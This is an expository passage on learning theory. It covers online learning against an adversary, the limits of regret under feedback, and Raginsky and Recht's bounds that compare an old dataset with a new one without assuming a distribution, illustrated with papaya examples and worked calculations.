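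Some easy classes also become impossible to learn. Softness thresholds have VC dimension 1, but an opponent can first present a papaya of softness 0.5 and decide its taste by tossing a coin. If it is tasty, the next papaya has softness 0.25, and if not, 0.75. By continuing to halve the interval, the opponent makes any learner wrong half the time on average, even though a single threshold fits all the labels. This could continue for only about 20 rounds with a million thresholds to choose from, but it can continue indefinitely with infinitely many.

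Regret doesn't fully deal with feedback either. It compares the learner's loss with what another model would have lost on the *same* sequence, but if growers respond to the newcomer's choices, another model would have led to a different sequence. For agents that imitate an expert, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found a partial solution in 2011. They let the agent act, asked the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and added those answers to the training data, which requires an expert who is willing to keep answering. A low-regret learner trained this way does well, on average over the rounds, in situations that its own actions produce.

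### Separating geometry from probability

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, also do without a distribution, but they keep the usual arrangement of training once and predicting afterwards. They object that nobody can verify, even in principle, that data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A steady decline in the quality of papayas through a season, for instance, can count against the assumption, but no finite record can confirm it. They add that "out-of-distribution" explains little, because people use the term both when a model fails on new data and when it does surprisingly well.

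Their alternative is to compare two actual datasets, one old and one new, and bound the error on the new one by the error on the old one plus a measure of how much they differ. For the minimum-norm solution, the result is

error on new data ≤ D² · (squared length of the weights that fit both datasets − squared length of the weights that fit the old one),

where the error is the average squared error. For a single new example, D is the distance from its features to the nearest weighted sum of the old examples' features.

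The old training example has features (1, 2) and label 5, so its minimum-norm solution is (1, 2), with squared length 5. Suppose the new example has features (1, 1) and label 4. The model predicts 3, so its squared error is 1. The nearest multiple of (1, 2) to (1, 1) is (0.6, 1.2), so D² = 0.2. The only weights that fit both examples are (3, 1), with squared length 10. The bound is therefore 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1, which equals the squared error.

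Computing the bound this way requires the new label, so it explains an error after the fact. Bounding the error in advance requires an assumption about the future, such as that some weights of squared length at most 6 will fit both examples. The squared error is then at most 0.2 × (6 − 5) = 0.2, so the new label must lie within 0.45 of the prediction. Unlike the existence of a distribution, this assumption about a particular dataset can be checked once the new labels arrive.

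The inequality also gives a guarantee for any sequence of examples, because it can be applied to each new example in turn. Each squared error is at most D² times the increase in the weights' squared length, and these increases cannot add up to more than the final squared length. If no input is longer than 1 and some weights of squared length 25 fit every label exactly, the squared errors add up to at most 25, however long the sequence. But when labels are noisy, the weights needed for a perfect fit grow longer as examples accumulate, so the guarantee weakens for the kind of data that makes interpolation puzzling.

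Raginsky and Recht show that a classical result about maximum-margin classifiers depends little on probability. Suppose a linear classifier can separate 10,000 examples, none longer than 1, with a margin of 0.2. If each example is left out in turn and classified by a maximum-margin classifier trained on the rest, there are at most 1/0.2² = 25 mistakes, whatever the source of the data. The i.i.d. assumption is needed only to extend the result from left-out examples to future ones, which gives a bound of about 0.25 per cent on the expected true risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the same inequality in 1974, but they assumed i.i.d. data from the start.

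Raginsky and Recht note that two kinds of classical result, PAC-Bayes bounds and uniform convergence bounds based on Rademacher complexity, do not carry over directly because probability is integral to them. Most of Raginsky and Recht's own theorems also concern linear models or convex losses. One covers non-convex losses under conditions on the shape of the loss near its minima, but if several models minimise the training loss, it shows only that at least one of them does well on the new data. An overparameterised network has many such minimisers, and the theorem does not establish whether training will find one that does well.
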